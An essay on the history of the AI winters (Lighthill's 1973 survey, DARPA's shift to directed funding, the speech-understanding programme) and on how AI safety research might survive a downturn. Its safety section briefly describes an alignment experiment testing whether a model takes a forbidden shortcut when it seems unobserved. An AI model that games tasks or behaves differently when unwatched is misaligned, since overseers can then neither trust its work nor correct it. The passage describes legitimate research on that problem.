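# What past AI winters suggest about keeping AI safety research going through a downturn

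## What were the AI winters?

An AI winter is a period of several years in which interest in artificial intelligence (AI) and funding for AI research fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Neural networks, the basis of current AI, also had a lean period from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the usual signs of a winter: research money dries up, companies shut their pilot projects, articles appear about why the technology failed, and scientists avoid the term AI in grant proposals.

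The field dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A private foundation paid for most of that meeting, but from the 1960s to the 1990s most American funding for AI came from the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives some reasons why early AI depended so heavily on the goodwill of government agencies. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors.

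### Where the name comes from

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel by describing a worst case, which he thought unlikely. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. McDermott asked the audience to suppose that in five years DARPA's large new AI programme had collapsed because its self-driving vehicles did not work. In this scenario, Japan had also given up its national computing project, every start-up had failed, big companies had lost interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists of the time feared would follow a nuclear war.

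Later accounts often credit the panel with describing a chain reaction that does not appear in the transcript. In this chain reaction, pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, funders then cut their budgets, and serious research ends. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) attributes the idea to Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher who wrote about the episode afterwards.

The panellists disagreed about how a winter would begin. Roger Schank, also of Yale, rejected the middle step in Crevier's chain, calling the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried instead about large companies that had set up AI groups with barely trained staff. When those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to people at the top of the Defense Department, which would hurt research funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointment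 would lead to cuts at all, since a customer whose system works less well than hoped mostly learns what the technology can do. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", and Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among expert-system firms but steady government funding.

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh judges that by the end of the decade Drew McDermott's worst case was coming true much as he had described it. That vindicates the forecast of a bust but doesn't establish how the bust happened. Crevier's chain of events is one historian's reconstruction, and others are possible.

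### Symbolic AI, expert systems and connectionism

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field until the 1990s, represents the world in explicit symbols and applies rules that people write. One example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SHRDLU kept a model of a table with coloured blocks and pyramids on it, and had a small routine for each verb it could handle. When told to lift a block that has a pyramid on top, a program of this kind searches through possible sequences of moves until it finds one that works, such as moving the pyramid and then lifting the block. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue that made SHRDLU famous, and that the program was never robust even in its tiny world.

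An expert system is a symbolic program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe wrote at Stanford University in the early 1970s, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections, and according to Defense Media Network it reached 69 per cent accuracy on a set of test cases. Under a typical rule, if a bacterium has a certain shape and reacts to a stain in a certain way, it probably belongs to a certain group. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions hold and feeds the conclusion of one into the conditions of the next, so an engineer can replace the medical rules with rules about another subject without rewriting the engine. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems without the rules, called "shells", along with Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language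 of American symbolic AI. Expert systems were brittle, in that a case slightly outside the rules could produce nonsense, and somebody had to keep the rules up to date by hand.

Connectionism is the study of intelligence through neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. A 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights (numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another), and these drove eight outputs. The machine learned from sample images rather than hand-written rules, strengthening or weakening its weights until its outputs fitted the images better.

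A perceptron with two inputs shows how the method works and one of its limits. Let each input, x₁ and x₂, be 0 or 1, and let the unit fire when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. With both weights at 1 and t at 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". But no choice of weights and threshold makes it fire only when exactly one input is on. The threshold t must be at least 0 so that the unit doesn't fire when both inputs are off, and w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t so that it fires for either input alone. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published limits of this sort in 1969. Adding layers of units between input and output removes these limits, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to backpropagation, a way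 of training such layers.

### A timeline

The dates below are approximate, and historians dispute some of them.

| Years | What lost money or support | What gained in the same years |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 onwards | Machine translation in the United States | Other AI research, on defence money |
| End of the 1960s to mid-1980s | Neural networks | Symbolic AI |
| 1974–1980 | AI in Britain; open-ended AI research on US defence money | Membership of the main AI society; early expert systems |
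| Early 1980s to 1987 | Little: these were boom years | Expert systems, Lisp machines and, from mid-decade, neural networks |
| 1987–1993 | Expert systems, Lisp machines, DARPA's AI programme | Neural networks, statistical language processing |
| Mid-1990s to mid-2000s | Neural networks | Probabilistic methods, data mining |

The 1966 funding cut affected only one application of AI, machine translation. That November, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of seven scientists working for US government agencies, published its report, *Language and Machines*. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* recounts that the panel found machine translation slower, more expensive and less accurate than human translators, and that funding stopped abruptly. The rest of AI did well in these years, and DARPA was building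 up large laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon.

Accounts differ on whether a general winter followed in the 1970s. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats the usual account, in which official reviews in Britain (by the mathematician James Lighthill) and the United States were so negative that funding and enthusiasm dropped in both countries. Haigh looked for the drop in enthusiasm and could not find it. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. The society as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared more often in books as the decade went on.

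Membership is cheap, and a laboratory can lose a large contract while its field gains members. Haigh's membership figures therefore don't rule out a loss of funding, and Haigh accepts that a slowdown in DARPA funding would have hurt the few laboratories that depended on it. People from those laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The 1970s seem to have been a winter for those whom certain funders had favoured and a period of growth for almost everyone else, which is a weaker claim than most timelines make.

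Funding returned in the early 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project, and the United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, whose collapse Drew McDermott imagined a year later. According to the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI research, including that programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

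The same figures complicate the conventional date of 1987 for the start of the second winter. DARPA did abandon its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of that year, cheaper general-purpose workstations were destroying the market for Lisp machines, and buyers were discovering how much expert systems cost to maintain. But federal funding in 1988 was still higher than the $257 million of 1987, so public money fell only after the market was in trouble. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an account by the AI researcher James Hendler, who traced the winter's causes to the government cuts of the 1970s and also blamed AI researchers for disowning expert systems just as industry was finding uses for them.

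The end of the second winter is harder to date than its start. Senator puts it in the mid-1990s. Haigh calls the period from the late 1980s a two-decade slump. In *Between the Booms* (2024), he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

Neural networks went in and out of fashion at almost the opposite times from symbolic AI. Computer scientists had largely dropped them by the end of the 1960s, when symbolic AI was well funded. Interest revived in the mid-1980s as faith in expert systems was waning, according to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). The field's main conference, now the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, started in 1987, the year most people say the bust began. In 1994 the head of the AI group at the University of Manchester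 told Haigh, then a student there, that AI had perhaps three "islands of success" and that neural networks were the most recent. After a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s, they went out of fashion again. This lean period is usually said to have ended in the mid-2000s, although Haigh regards neural networks as marginal until the 2010s.

Other approaches also grew while the expert-system companies were failing. By about 1992, researchers in language processing had largely replaced hand-written grammar rules with statistics gathered from large collections of text. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The word "winter" therefore obscures how much a scientist's prospects in 1990 depended on their method, country and funder.

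### AI safety research, and why its survival is a separate question

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes technical alignment, which is work on making systems behave as the people responsible for them intend; evaluation, which tests systems for dangerous abilities or behavior; and governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions that bind those who build and use AI. In a simple alignment experiment, researchers might give a model a task that it can finish honestly or by a forbidden shortcut, and count how often it takes the shortcut when there are signs that nobody is checking. They would then change its training and count again.

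AI safety research hardly existed as a funded field during the earlier winters, so none of them tested it. On the 1984 panel, Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, came closest to the subject when he urged AI researchers to take a public position on the harm their systems might do, much as people expected physicists to worry about arms control. The winters offer evidence about safety research only by analogy with other kinds of work that lost favour or money.

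Even so, the timeline gives a good reason not to assume that safety research will do well or badly whenever AI as a whole does. Parts of the field have repeatedly declined while the rest grew. AI as a whole has long since found the customers it lacked in the 1970s, but much of the benefit of safety work goes to the public, so a company short of cash might cut a good deal of it without losing a sale that year. On the other hand, a charity or government that pays for safety research because it is concerned about AI's dangers has no obvious reason to stop when AI firms earn less.

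The need for safety research may not fall when funding does. Funders in the 1970s and late 1980s withdrew largely because AI systems had disappointed them, and systems that do not work seldom need much safety research. At the end of 2026, AI capabilities are advancing fast even though AI shares have fallen steeply. A long slump might slow that advance and give safety researchers more time, but existing models would still be in use.

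## What did the Lighthill report do to British AI researchers?

In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science in Britain, published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who saw little promise in the central part of the field. Funding for basic AI research then fell, Edinburgh lost its robot project, and some researchers emigrated. But most researchers kept working in AI, and the groups at Sussex and Essex grew. A historian later found that about one in seven of the British AI researchers whose careers could be traced left the field between 1964 and 1980.

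### Why the council asked for a survey

Much of the trouble began at the University of Edinburgh. The university's *History of AI at Edinburgh* dates AI research there to 1963, when Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who was then Reader in Surgical Science, set up a small research group in a flat. According to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, a large Science Research Council (SRC) grant paid for a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. Michie held the grant jointly with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in memory, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied vision.

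Among the founders, Michie hoped to build machines that could think and learn, while Longuet-Higgins saw computers as a tool for studying the human mind. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's archivist, recounts in *Brain boxes* that Gregory left for Bristol in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council. He had handled much of the department's routine administration, and the others quarrelled over who should take it on and over access to computers. The university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a department of its own.

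Edinburgh was also pressing the SRC to buy it a DEC-10 (formerly called the PDP-10), the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the arguments for buying it, which appeared in papers the SRC printed with Lighthill's survey. Michie wanted the machine mainly for its software, because American laboratories were building a shared stock of AI languages and programs that British computers could not run. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, doubted that any British group would get far without a DEC-10, since students who trained in America would come home unable to continue their work. Michie admitted that depending on an import was embarrassing, and proposed that Britain develop equivalent software for its own computers, with the project at full speed by about 1977. Supporting AI therefore meant that the SRC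 would have to pay for an expensive foreign computer as well as salaries.

The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill held a chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work in fluid dynamics, but he had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and his papers show that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). Agar also found that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the survey was less independent than it looked. Lighthill didn't necessarily write what he was told, though, because Agar argues that he believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that he would disapprove of research on robots that stack toy blocks.

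Flowers also bypassed the SRC's usual procedure. In June 1972 the SRC published a review by its own computing committee, which singled out machine intelligence for more support. According to Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, Flowers read a draft of that review and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis, and nobody referred Lighthill's report to the full council. Officially, the SRC remained committed to expanding the field. Michie lost more than anyone in the affair and was hardly neutral, but Lighthill also wrote that the chairman decided to commission him.

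### What Lighthill concluded

Lighthill sorted AI research by purpose into three lettered categories. A stood for advanced automation, meaning machines that take over a particular human job, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. C stood for computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists build models of the brain or of behaviour and compare them with experimental data. B, the category between them, stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines and programs that imitate some human ability without doing a useful job, including chess programs and SHRDLU, Winograd's program that discussed coloured blocks. Lighthill thought the only good reason to fund such work was that it might feed ideas into automation and brain research and hold them together as one subject.

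Lighthill judged that automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped. The work meant to connect the two had failed, which made him doubt that AI was a coherent field.

Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possible sequences of choices as a problem takes more steps. With ten choices at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programs reduced the search by using heuristics, or rules of thumb, but Lighthill pointed out that these came from people. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, succeeded because its makers had built in a great deal of chemical knowledge. Chess programs used measures of a good position that people had devised,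 and played at about the level of an English county club player. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program was as remote as ever. He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, with some of its useful parts joining engineering and others joining psychology and neurobiology.

SHRDLU was the obvious counterexample to Lighthill's argument, and he discussed it in a long postscript. He admired the program but noted that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table top. He thought a wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

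Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British projects. The SRC and its committees were responsible for deciding whose funding to cut.

### The replies

Sutherland wrote the longest reply in the SRC's volume. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not any animal or factory uses them. He argued that this research had mostly supplied ideas to other fields rather than taken ideas from them. For example, list processing, a way of handling symbols in flexible chains, came from basic AI and spread through computing. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and finding good heuristics was part of their work. Sutherland also argued that without a central field to train people, automation and brain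 modelling would run out of researchers.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in support of Lighthill. Sutherland had credited AI with the recent discovery that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Needham objected that he had first met that idea 16 years earlier, in language research that did not call itself AI. He thought "artificial intelligence" was too vague a label to have a policy about, and warned the SRC against either cutting AI off or giving it privileged access to money.

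Michie replied that robots were test equipment, like the wind tunnels engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. Nobody would call wind-tunnel building the bridge between aircraft and birds, he argued, and the true bridge in AI was a theory of intelligence, which was still at a primitive stage. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions. Agar thinks Lighthill's scheme must derive from a drawing in Michie's own 1964 study of British computing research, which showed AI as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them.

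The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, raised an objection similar to Sutherland's in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill's classification left out what was or should be AI's main scientific work, the study of problems and how to solve them, regardless of who or what solves them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a success for ordinary engineering. McCarthy answered that it worked because radio signals guided the plane to a clear, straight runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI. But he also thought that too many AI papers reported that a program had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general schemes kept promising too much. In *Lessons from the Lighthill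 Flap* (1990), McCarthy added that Lighthill's classification had never been accepted.

These replies answer Lighthill's categories well, but they are weaker on the question the SRC had to decide, which was whether Britain should pay for the work. Sutherland, the most thorough defender of basic AI, thought Britain had little first-class work in the field, and that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once, and asked instead for five to seven years of generous support for any individual who could contribute. Michie used part of his reply to reject Sutherland's low opinion of British work. Longuet-Higgins, another leading figure in Michie's School at Edinburgh, mostly agreed with Lighthill. In his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for the study of thought and perception that he believed AI should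 serve.

Support from abroad came after the SRC had already acted. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers, and in June the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution. Michie dates the end of Freddy, Edinburgh's robot with a camera and a mechanical hand, to February 1973, two months before he says the survey appeared in print. Officials had been reading the survey privately since the previous year.

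### Where people went

In 1974 Edinburgh separated the people who could not work together. It put Michie in a small Machine Intelligence Research Unit and created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, who had led the university's work on computational logic. James Howe, a psychologist who had worked with Gregory at Cambridge, succeeded Meltzer in 1977 and ran the department until 1996. The new department taught undergraduates and designed one of the world's first undergraduate AI courses. It had only four academic staff by 1979.

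Longuet-Higgins resigned in 1974 and moved to Sussex, where he worked on computer vision. Bushell thinks that siding with Lighthill had damaged Longuet-Higgins's relations with Michie and probably hastened the move. Sussex and Essex both expanded their AI work during the 1970s, while Aberdeen's AI unit closed. Other researchers went abroad in what Michie calls a "mass exodus", and he says most of those who lost their posts found new ones overseas. He adds, plausibly but without giving a count, that the most gifted tend to go first because other laboratories want them most.

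Lighthill saw the results very differently. In a November 1982 letter quoted by Agar, he told the chairman of the SRC's successor, which was reviewing British AI again, that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". By his account, difficulties within the old department had driven out Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and the reorganisation let the main work proceed satisfactorily while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

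Some of this fits the record. The quarrel predated the survey, and Gregory had left before Flowers approached Lighthill. The university was already thinking of splitting the department and might well have done so anyway. But Longuet-Higgins left after the survey, partly, it seems, because of the argument it caused, and a department with four academics was not obviously flourishing. The 1982 reviewers, who included Needham, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that even people sympathetic to Lighthill thought Edinburgh had become too weak.

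### Did support end almost everywhere?

Many short histories of AI state that after Lighthill the British government ended support for AI at nearly all universities. *Development and establishment in artificial intelligence* (1982), by the historian of science James Fleck, gives a milder account, in which money moved towards cognitive science and other funders reduced the effect of the cuts. The Dalle Molle Foundation, a private Swiss body, also gave researchers a place to work abroad. Fleck counts about 250 publications between 1975 and 1980, roughly 42 a year, from Edinburgh, where AI research had supposedly been shut down.

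For comparison, Michie's department listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973, about 13 a year. The two figures don't show that output rose, because Michie's was only one of several AI groups at Edinburgh before the survey, but they do make a general shutdown hard to believe. Publication counts can still hide losses, because a logician needs little more than a salary and some computer time, and can go on publishing after a project that needs a robot, a workshop and several engineers has closed.

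Chilton Computing describes the damage as a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade. That is compatible with Fleck's evidence. Research continued, but nobody started another large national programme until the 1980s. An AI researcher in Britain in 1976 could probably have found some support for work on language, vision or logic, but would have had great trouble replacing the Freddy robot.

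### How many researchers left the field

Fleck also identified about 150 people who worked on AI in Britain between 1964 and 1980 and tried to follow their careers. Of these, 50 moved between research centres, 43 stayed where they were and 15 left the field. He could not trace the other 40 to 50.

The traced group therefore numbers 108, of whom 15, or about 14 per cent, left AI. If the total was exactly 150, another 42 people were not traced. The share who left would be 10 per cent (15 of 150) if all 42 stayed in AI, and 38 per cent (57 of 150) if they all left. The true share is probably above 14 per cent, because people who give up research stop publishing and are harder to find, but even at 38 per cent most researchers would have stayed.

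The totals don't show how much of this loss was due to Lighthill. The period starts nine years before his survey was published, so some of the 15 may have left AI while money was plentiful. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require comparing departure rates before and after 1973, which the totals don't allow. They also can't be used to settle Michie's complaint about emigration, because someone who left Edinburgh for California and kept doing AI had not left the field, though Britain had lost a researcher. The totals also leave out students who would have entered AI in 1975 but chose something else because there were no grants.

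Even so, more of the traced researchers changed centres than stayed where they were. Many could continue in AI only if another group would take them.

### What protected a group

Dependence on a single funder did the most obvious harm. One large SRC grant had created the Edinburgh department, which became vulnerable as soon as the SRC lost confidence in it. Gregory had left with funding from the Medical Research Council. Longuet-Higgins held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988, so he could oppose his colleagues, resign from Edinburgh and continue working at Sussex. Income from industry offered less protection than one might expect. Michie liked projects with industrial uses and helped to launch a company that sold software for POP-2, a programming language from his department, but this did not save the robot project.

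Teaching also helped. Agar quotes Fleck's judgment that other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, were hostile to the old Edinburgh group because it did so much research and so little teaching. A university has little reason to keep a research group without students once its grant ends. The department that Edinburgh set up in 1974 had courses to run, and it survived with very few people until funding returned.

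The report's effect on researchers also depended on whether they could move into a neighbouring subject. Lighthill had approved of computer models in psychology, and the SRC paid for research on the psychology of language through its biological sciences committee, separately from the engineering board that funded AI. Someone who studied how people understand sentences could apply to that committee as a psychologist or linguist and continue much of the same research, while robot builders had fewer alternative sources of funding.

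Michie argued that such moves did harm because they separated the people who built AI systems from those who studied the mind. His example was the expert system. Psychologists knew that skilled people often can't put their skill into words, yet engineers in the 1980s tried to build large systems by asking specialists to explain their rules. Michie thought closer contact would have prevented this expensive mistake. He had a stake in the argument, since he favoured a rival method in which programs learned rules from examples of experts' decisions.

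Fleck counted the Edinburgh group's publicity among the causes of hostility towards it, and Lighthill used bold forecasts in his case against the field, citing letters in which respected scientists suggested that a machine with all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s. Michie was the most prominent figure in British AI and lost the most. But he also had the most expensive equipment, relied heavily on the SRC and was in open conflict with a colleague, and any of these might explain his losses. The evidence that avoiding publicity protects a group is therefore weaker than the evidence that having a second funder does. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins both had a second funder when they left Edinburgh.

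## Why did American defence money for AI shrink in the 1970s?

The US Defense Department kept paying for AI in the 1970s, but it became much less willing to pay for research with no stated military use. Congress signalled the change in a 1969 law, though the law's strict test of military use applied to only one year's money. Managers at DARPA, the department's research agency, did more to put the change into practice. They ended a large speech-recognition programme and moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). MIT, Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University seem to have kept most of their support, though the surviving figures are poor.

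### How DARPA paid for AI in the 1960s

ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, set up an office for computing research in 1962. The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, believed AI was a key to better military command systems. He looked for talented people and let them choose most of their own problems. "I was just deliberately trying to get the best people I could find," he said in an interview quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of the office.

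Most of the AI money went to a few places. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Stanford became a major centre after John McCarthy moved there in 1963, and two years later a larger allocation paid for better computers and five team projects. SRI started an AI centre in 1966 and later built Shakey, a robot that required basic research on planning, language and vision. A second tier of universities, including Rutgers and Maryland, received less.

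Thomas Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that DARPA supported these groups without formal competition or a commitment to particular results. Its support could also continue when a researcher changed universities. Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*, records that the agency recruited Feigenbaum in 1964 to work on a shared computer system at Berkeley, and that it supported his AI research after he moved to Stanford the next year.

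The arrangement suited graduate training because students could follow a problem from one part of AI into another. But it relied on a few officials who already knew the researchers. Licklider had taught at MIT and later returned there, and the directors of the computing office usually chose their own successors. The laboratories had little practice justifying themselves to anyone outside this circle.

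### What the Mansfield Amendment required

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over university science. In *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the U.S. Congress barred the Defense Department from funding any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This clause is called the Mansfield Amendment after its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield. The requirement was hard for basic research to meet. For example, a study of how computers recognise shapes might one day help a pilot find a target, but that connection is neither direct nor specific.

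The clause covered only funds that the same act authorised, for the fiscal year ending in June 1970. In October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* replaced it with a much looser rule, which required only that the Secretary of Defense judge a project to have a "potential relationship" to a military function. Almost any AI project could meet that test. The strict version had been gone for more than two years by 1973, the date Haigh gives for the restriction.

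The strict test had some effect while it lasted. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, covers what happened to government-owned equipment from projects that failed the test. Some programme managers expected to do little more than rewrite project descriptions to emphasise applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. It also concludes that the amendment, and the public mood behind it, shortened how long defence funders would wait for results. From then on, researchers had to show mission relevance, meaning that their work served the funder's own practical task.

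### From open grants to directed projects

Lawrence Roberts became director of DARPA's computing office in 1969, the year of the amendment, and gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget. Much of AI's money had previously come through broader projects such as Project MAC. Once AI had its own line, DARPA had to justify the spending to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress, so it asked the laboratories for more interim reports and more tangible results.

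The type of funding also changed. The Pentagon labels basic research 6.1 and "exploratory development", the next step towards a usable product, 6.2. The computing office at first classified all its computer research as 6.1. By the early 1970s, 6.2 work made up more than half of the office's budget, and it accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971. The office could therefore expand while its budget for basic research declined.

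When Licklider returned to run the office in January 1974, he had much less freedom. DARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, would not accept a proposal without milestones (intermediate results promised by set dates). Licklider admired the ideas in one Stanford proposal, but the proposers had to restructure it completely because it had no milestones. Telepolis reports that Les Earnest later objected, "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

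George Heilmeier, an electronics researcher known for inventing the liquid crystal display, succeeded Lukasik around the start of 1975. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled a visitor telling him that his job was to get money to researchers, not to question them. He also complained that AI groups wrote no reports from which he could judge their progress and expected money without submitting proposals. Heilmeier read every funding order before signing it, and he and his staff put a standard set of questions to each project:

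- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it now, and where do existing methods fall short?
- What does your approach add, and what makes you expect it to work?
- If it succeeds, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How long will it take, and how much will it cost?
- What are the "midterm and final exams"?

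DARPA still uses a version of this list, known as the Heilmeier Catechism. The version in a DARPA video (Shortridge, 2024) replaces the reference to national security with "Who cares?"

Researchers proposing a good basic research project can answer the first three questions, but the others are easier to answer for projects whose end point is already known. In 1975, a group studying how a program might represent everyday knowledge could describe its approach and explain what was wrong with existing ones, but any completion date or final exam would have been largely a guess. Still, Heilmeier's complaint was reasonable, because an official who could not understand the work and received no useful reports could not tell a slow but promising project from a failing one.

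In April 1975 Licklider warned the researchers he funded that DARPA's leadership was coming to "devalue basic research" in favour of solving immediate military problems. He left that year. Heilmeier chose David Russell, an army colonel, as the next director of the computing office instead of letting Licklider name a successor.

### The Speech Understanding Research programme

The speech programme was DARPA's attempt to give AI a definite target. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to Roberts, the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought computers would never understand speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anybody. An advisory group that included Licklider and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon reduced this to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number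 of people on a restricted subject.

DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts planned to follow this with another five-year project. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation (SDC) and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. At the end, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). Nobody tested the system that SRI and SDC built together.

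HARPY came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them. Much of its performance came from built-in information about which sentences were possible. If any of 1,000 words can follow any other, a five-word sentence has 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible forms. If the grammar allows only ten choices at each step, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, which makes the task far easier even though the vocabulary is still 1,000 words. Meeting a vocabulary target alone therefore leaves a lot of room for argument about whether a system really understands speech.

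DARPA and its contractors had not fully agreed on the tests when the programme began. Some people, including research managers at DARPA, concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency did not continue it for the second five years. It ran for its planned term, with demonstrations in 1976, although popular accounts sometimes say that DARPA cancelled it in 1974.

Participants also disagreed about why the speech programme ended. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but lacked an impressive device to show for it. Marvin Denicoff, who managed computing research for the Navy, said that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate AI altogether, had asked the JASONs (a group of academic scientists who advise the Defense Department) to review the field, and after a bitter fight had settled for ending the speech programme as his "one pound of flesh". Heilmeier remembered "some fine research"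 in AI and a compromise in which both sides gave a little. All three were recalling events years later and had a stake in the argument, and Denicoff had championed the speech work. Heilmeier's motives are therefore harder to establish than the dispute over the tests.

The research did prove useful. Carnegie Mellon's programme included DRAGON, a system that used the statistics of sounds and word sequences instead of rules of grammar. Its creators, James and Janet Baker, moved to IBM, which continued speech research without follow-on funding from DARPA. They later founded a company that sold speech-recognition software. When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to evaluate the results.

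### How much money AI lost

The total amount of defence money that AI lost is uncertain because the available figures also include computer networks and hardware. By those figures, DARPA's computing office spent $9 million in 1962 and $23 million in 1970. The speech programme's $3 million a year equalled about 13 per cent of the office's 1970 spending, so its end was a substantial loss for the groups that had expected it to continue. Defence funding for mathematics and computer science combined fell to a two-decade low in 1975.

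The National Research Council's history gives no annual figures for AI funding in the 1970s, as its tables of federal AI spending begin in 1984. In its account of Roberts's time as director, which ended in 1973, it states that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", but this tells us little about the years under Heilmeier. Inflation was also high in the 1970s, so a grant that stayed level in dollars bought less each year.

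Better figures may exist in DARPA's files, but historians have had trouble getting access to those files. The National Research Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of its later AI programme, but they report that they never gained complete access to the agency's records and found more and better documents in the garages and attics of former staff. Newell recalled in an interview that Heilmeier had complained that DARPA had already spent $35 million "getting this started", but a recollection is weaker evidence than financial records, and it's unclear exactly what the sum covered.

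### What caused the change

The timing suggests that the Mansfield Amendment did not directly cause the cuts of the mid-1970s. Its strict test had lapsed before the speech programme began, and DARPA ended that programme under the looser rule that replaced it. The amendment probably mattered more because officials knew that Congress might again ask what a project was for.

General budget pressure explains part of the decline. The Vietnam War squeezed the Pentagon's research spending, and Heilmeier recalled having to "fight for every dollar" while some members of Congress tried to move research money into weapons systems. Funding for mathematics and computer science as a whole reached a low point in 1975, so disappointment with AI can't explain all of the decline.

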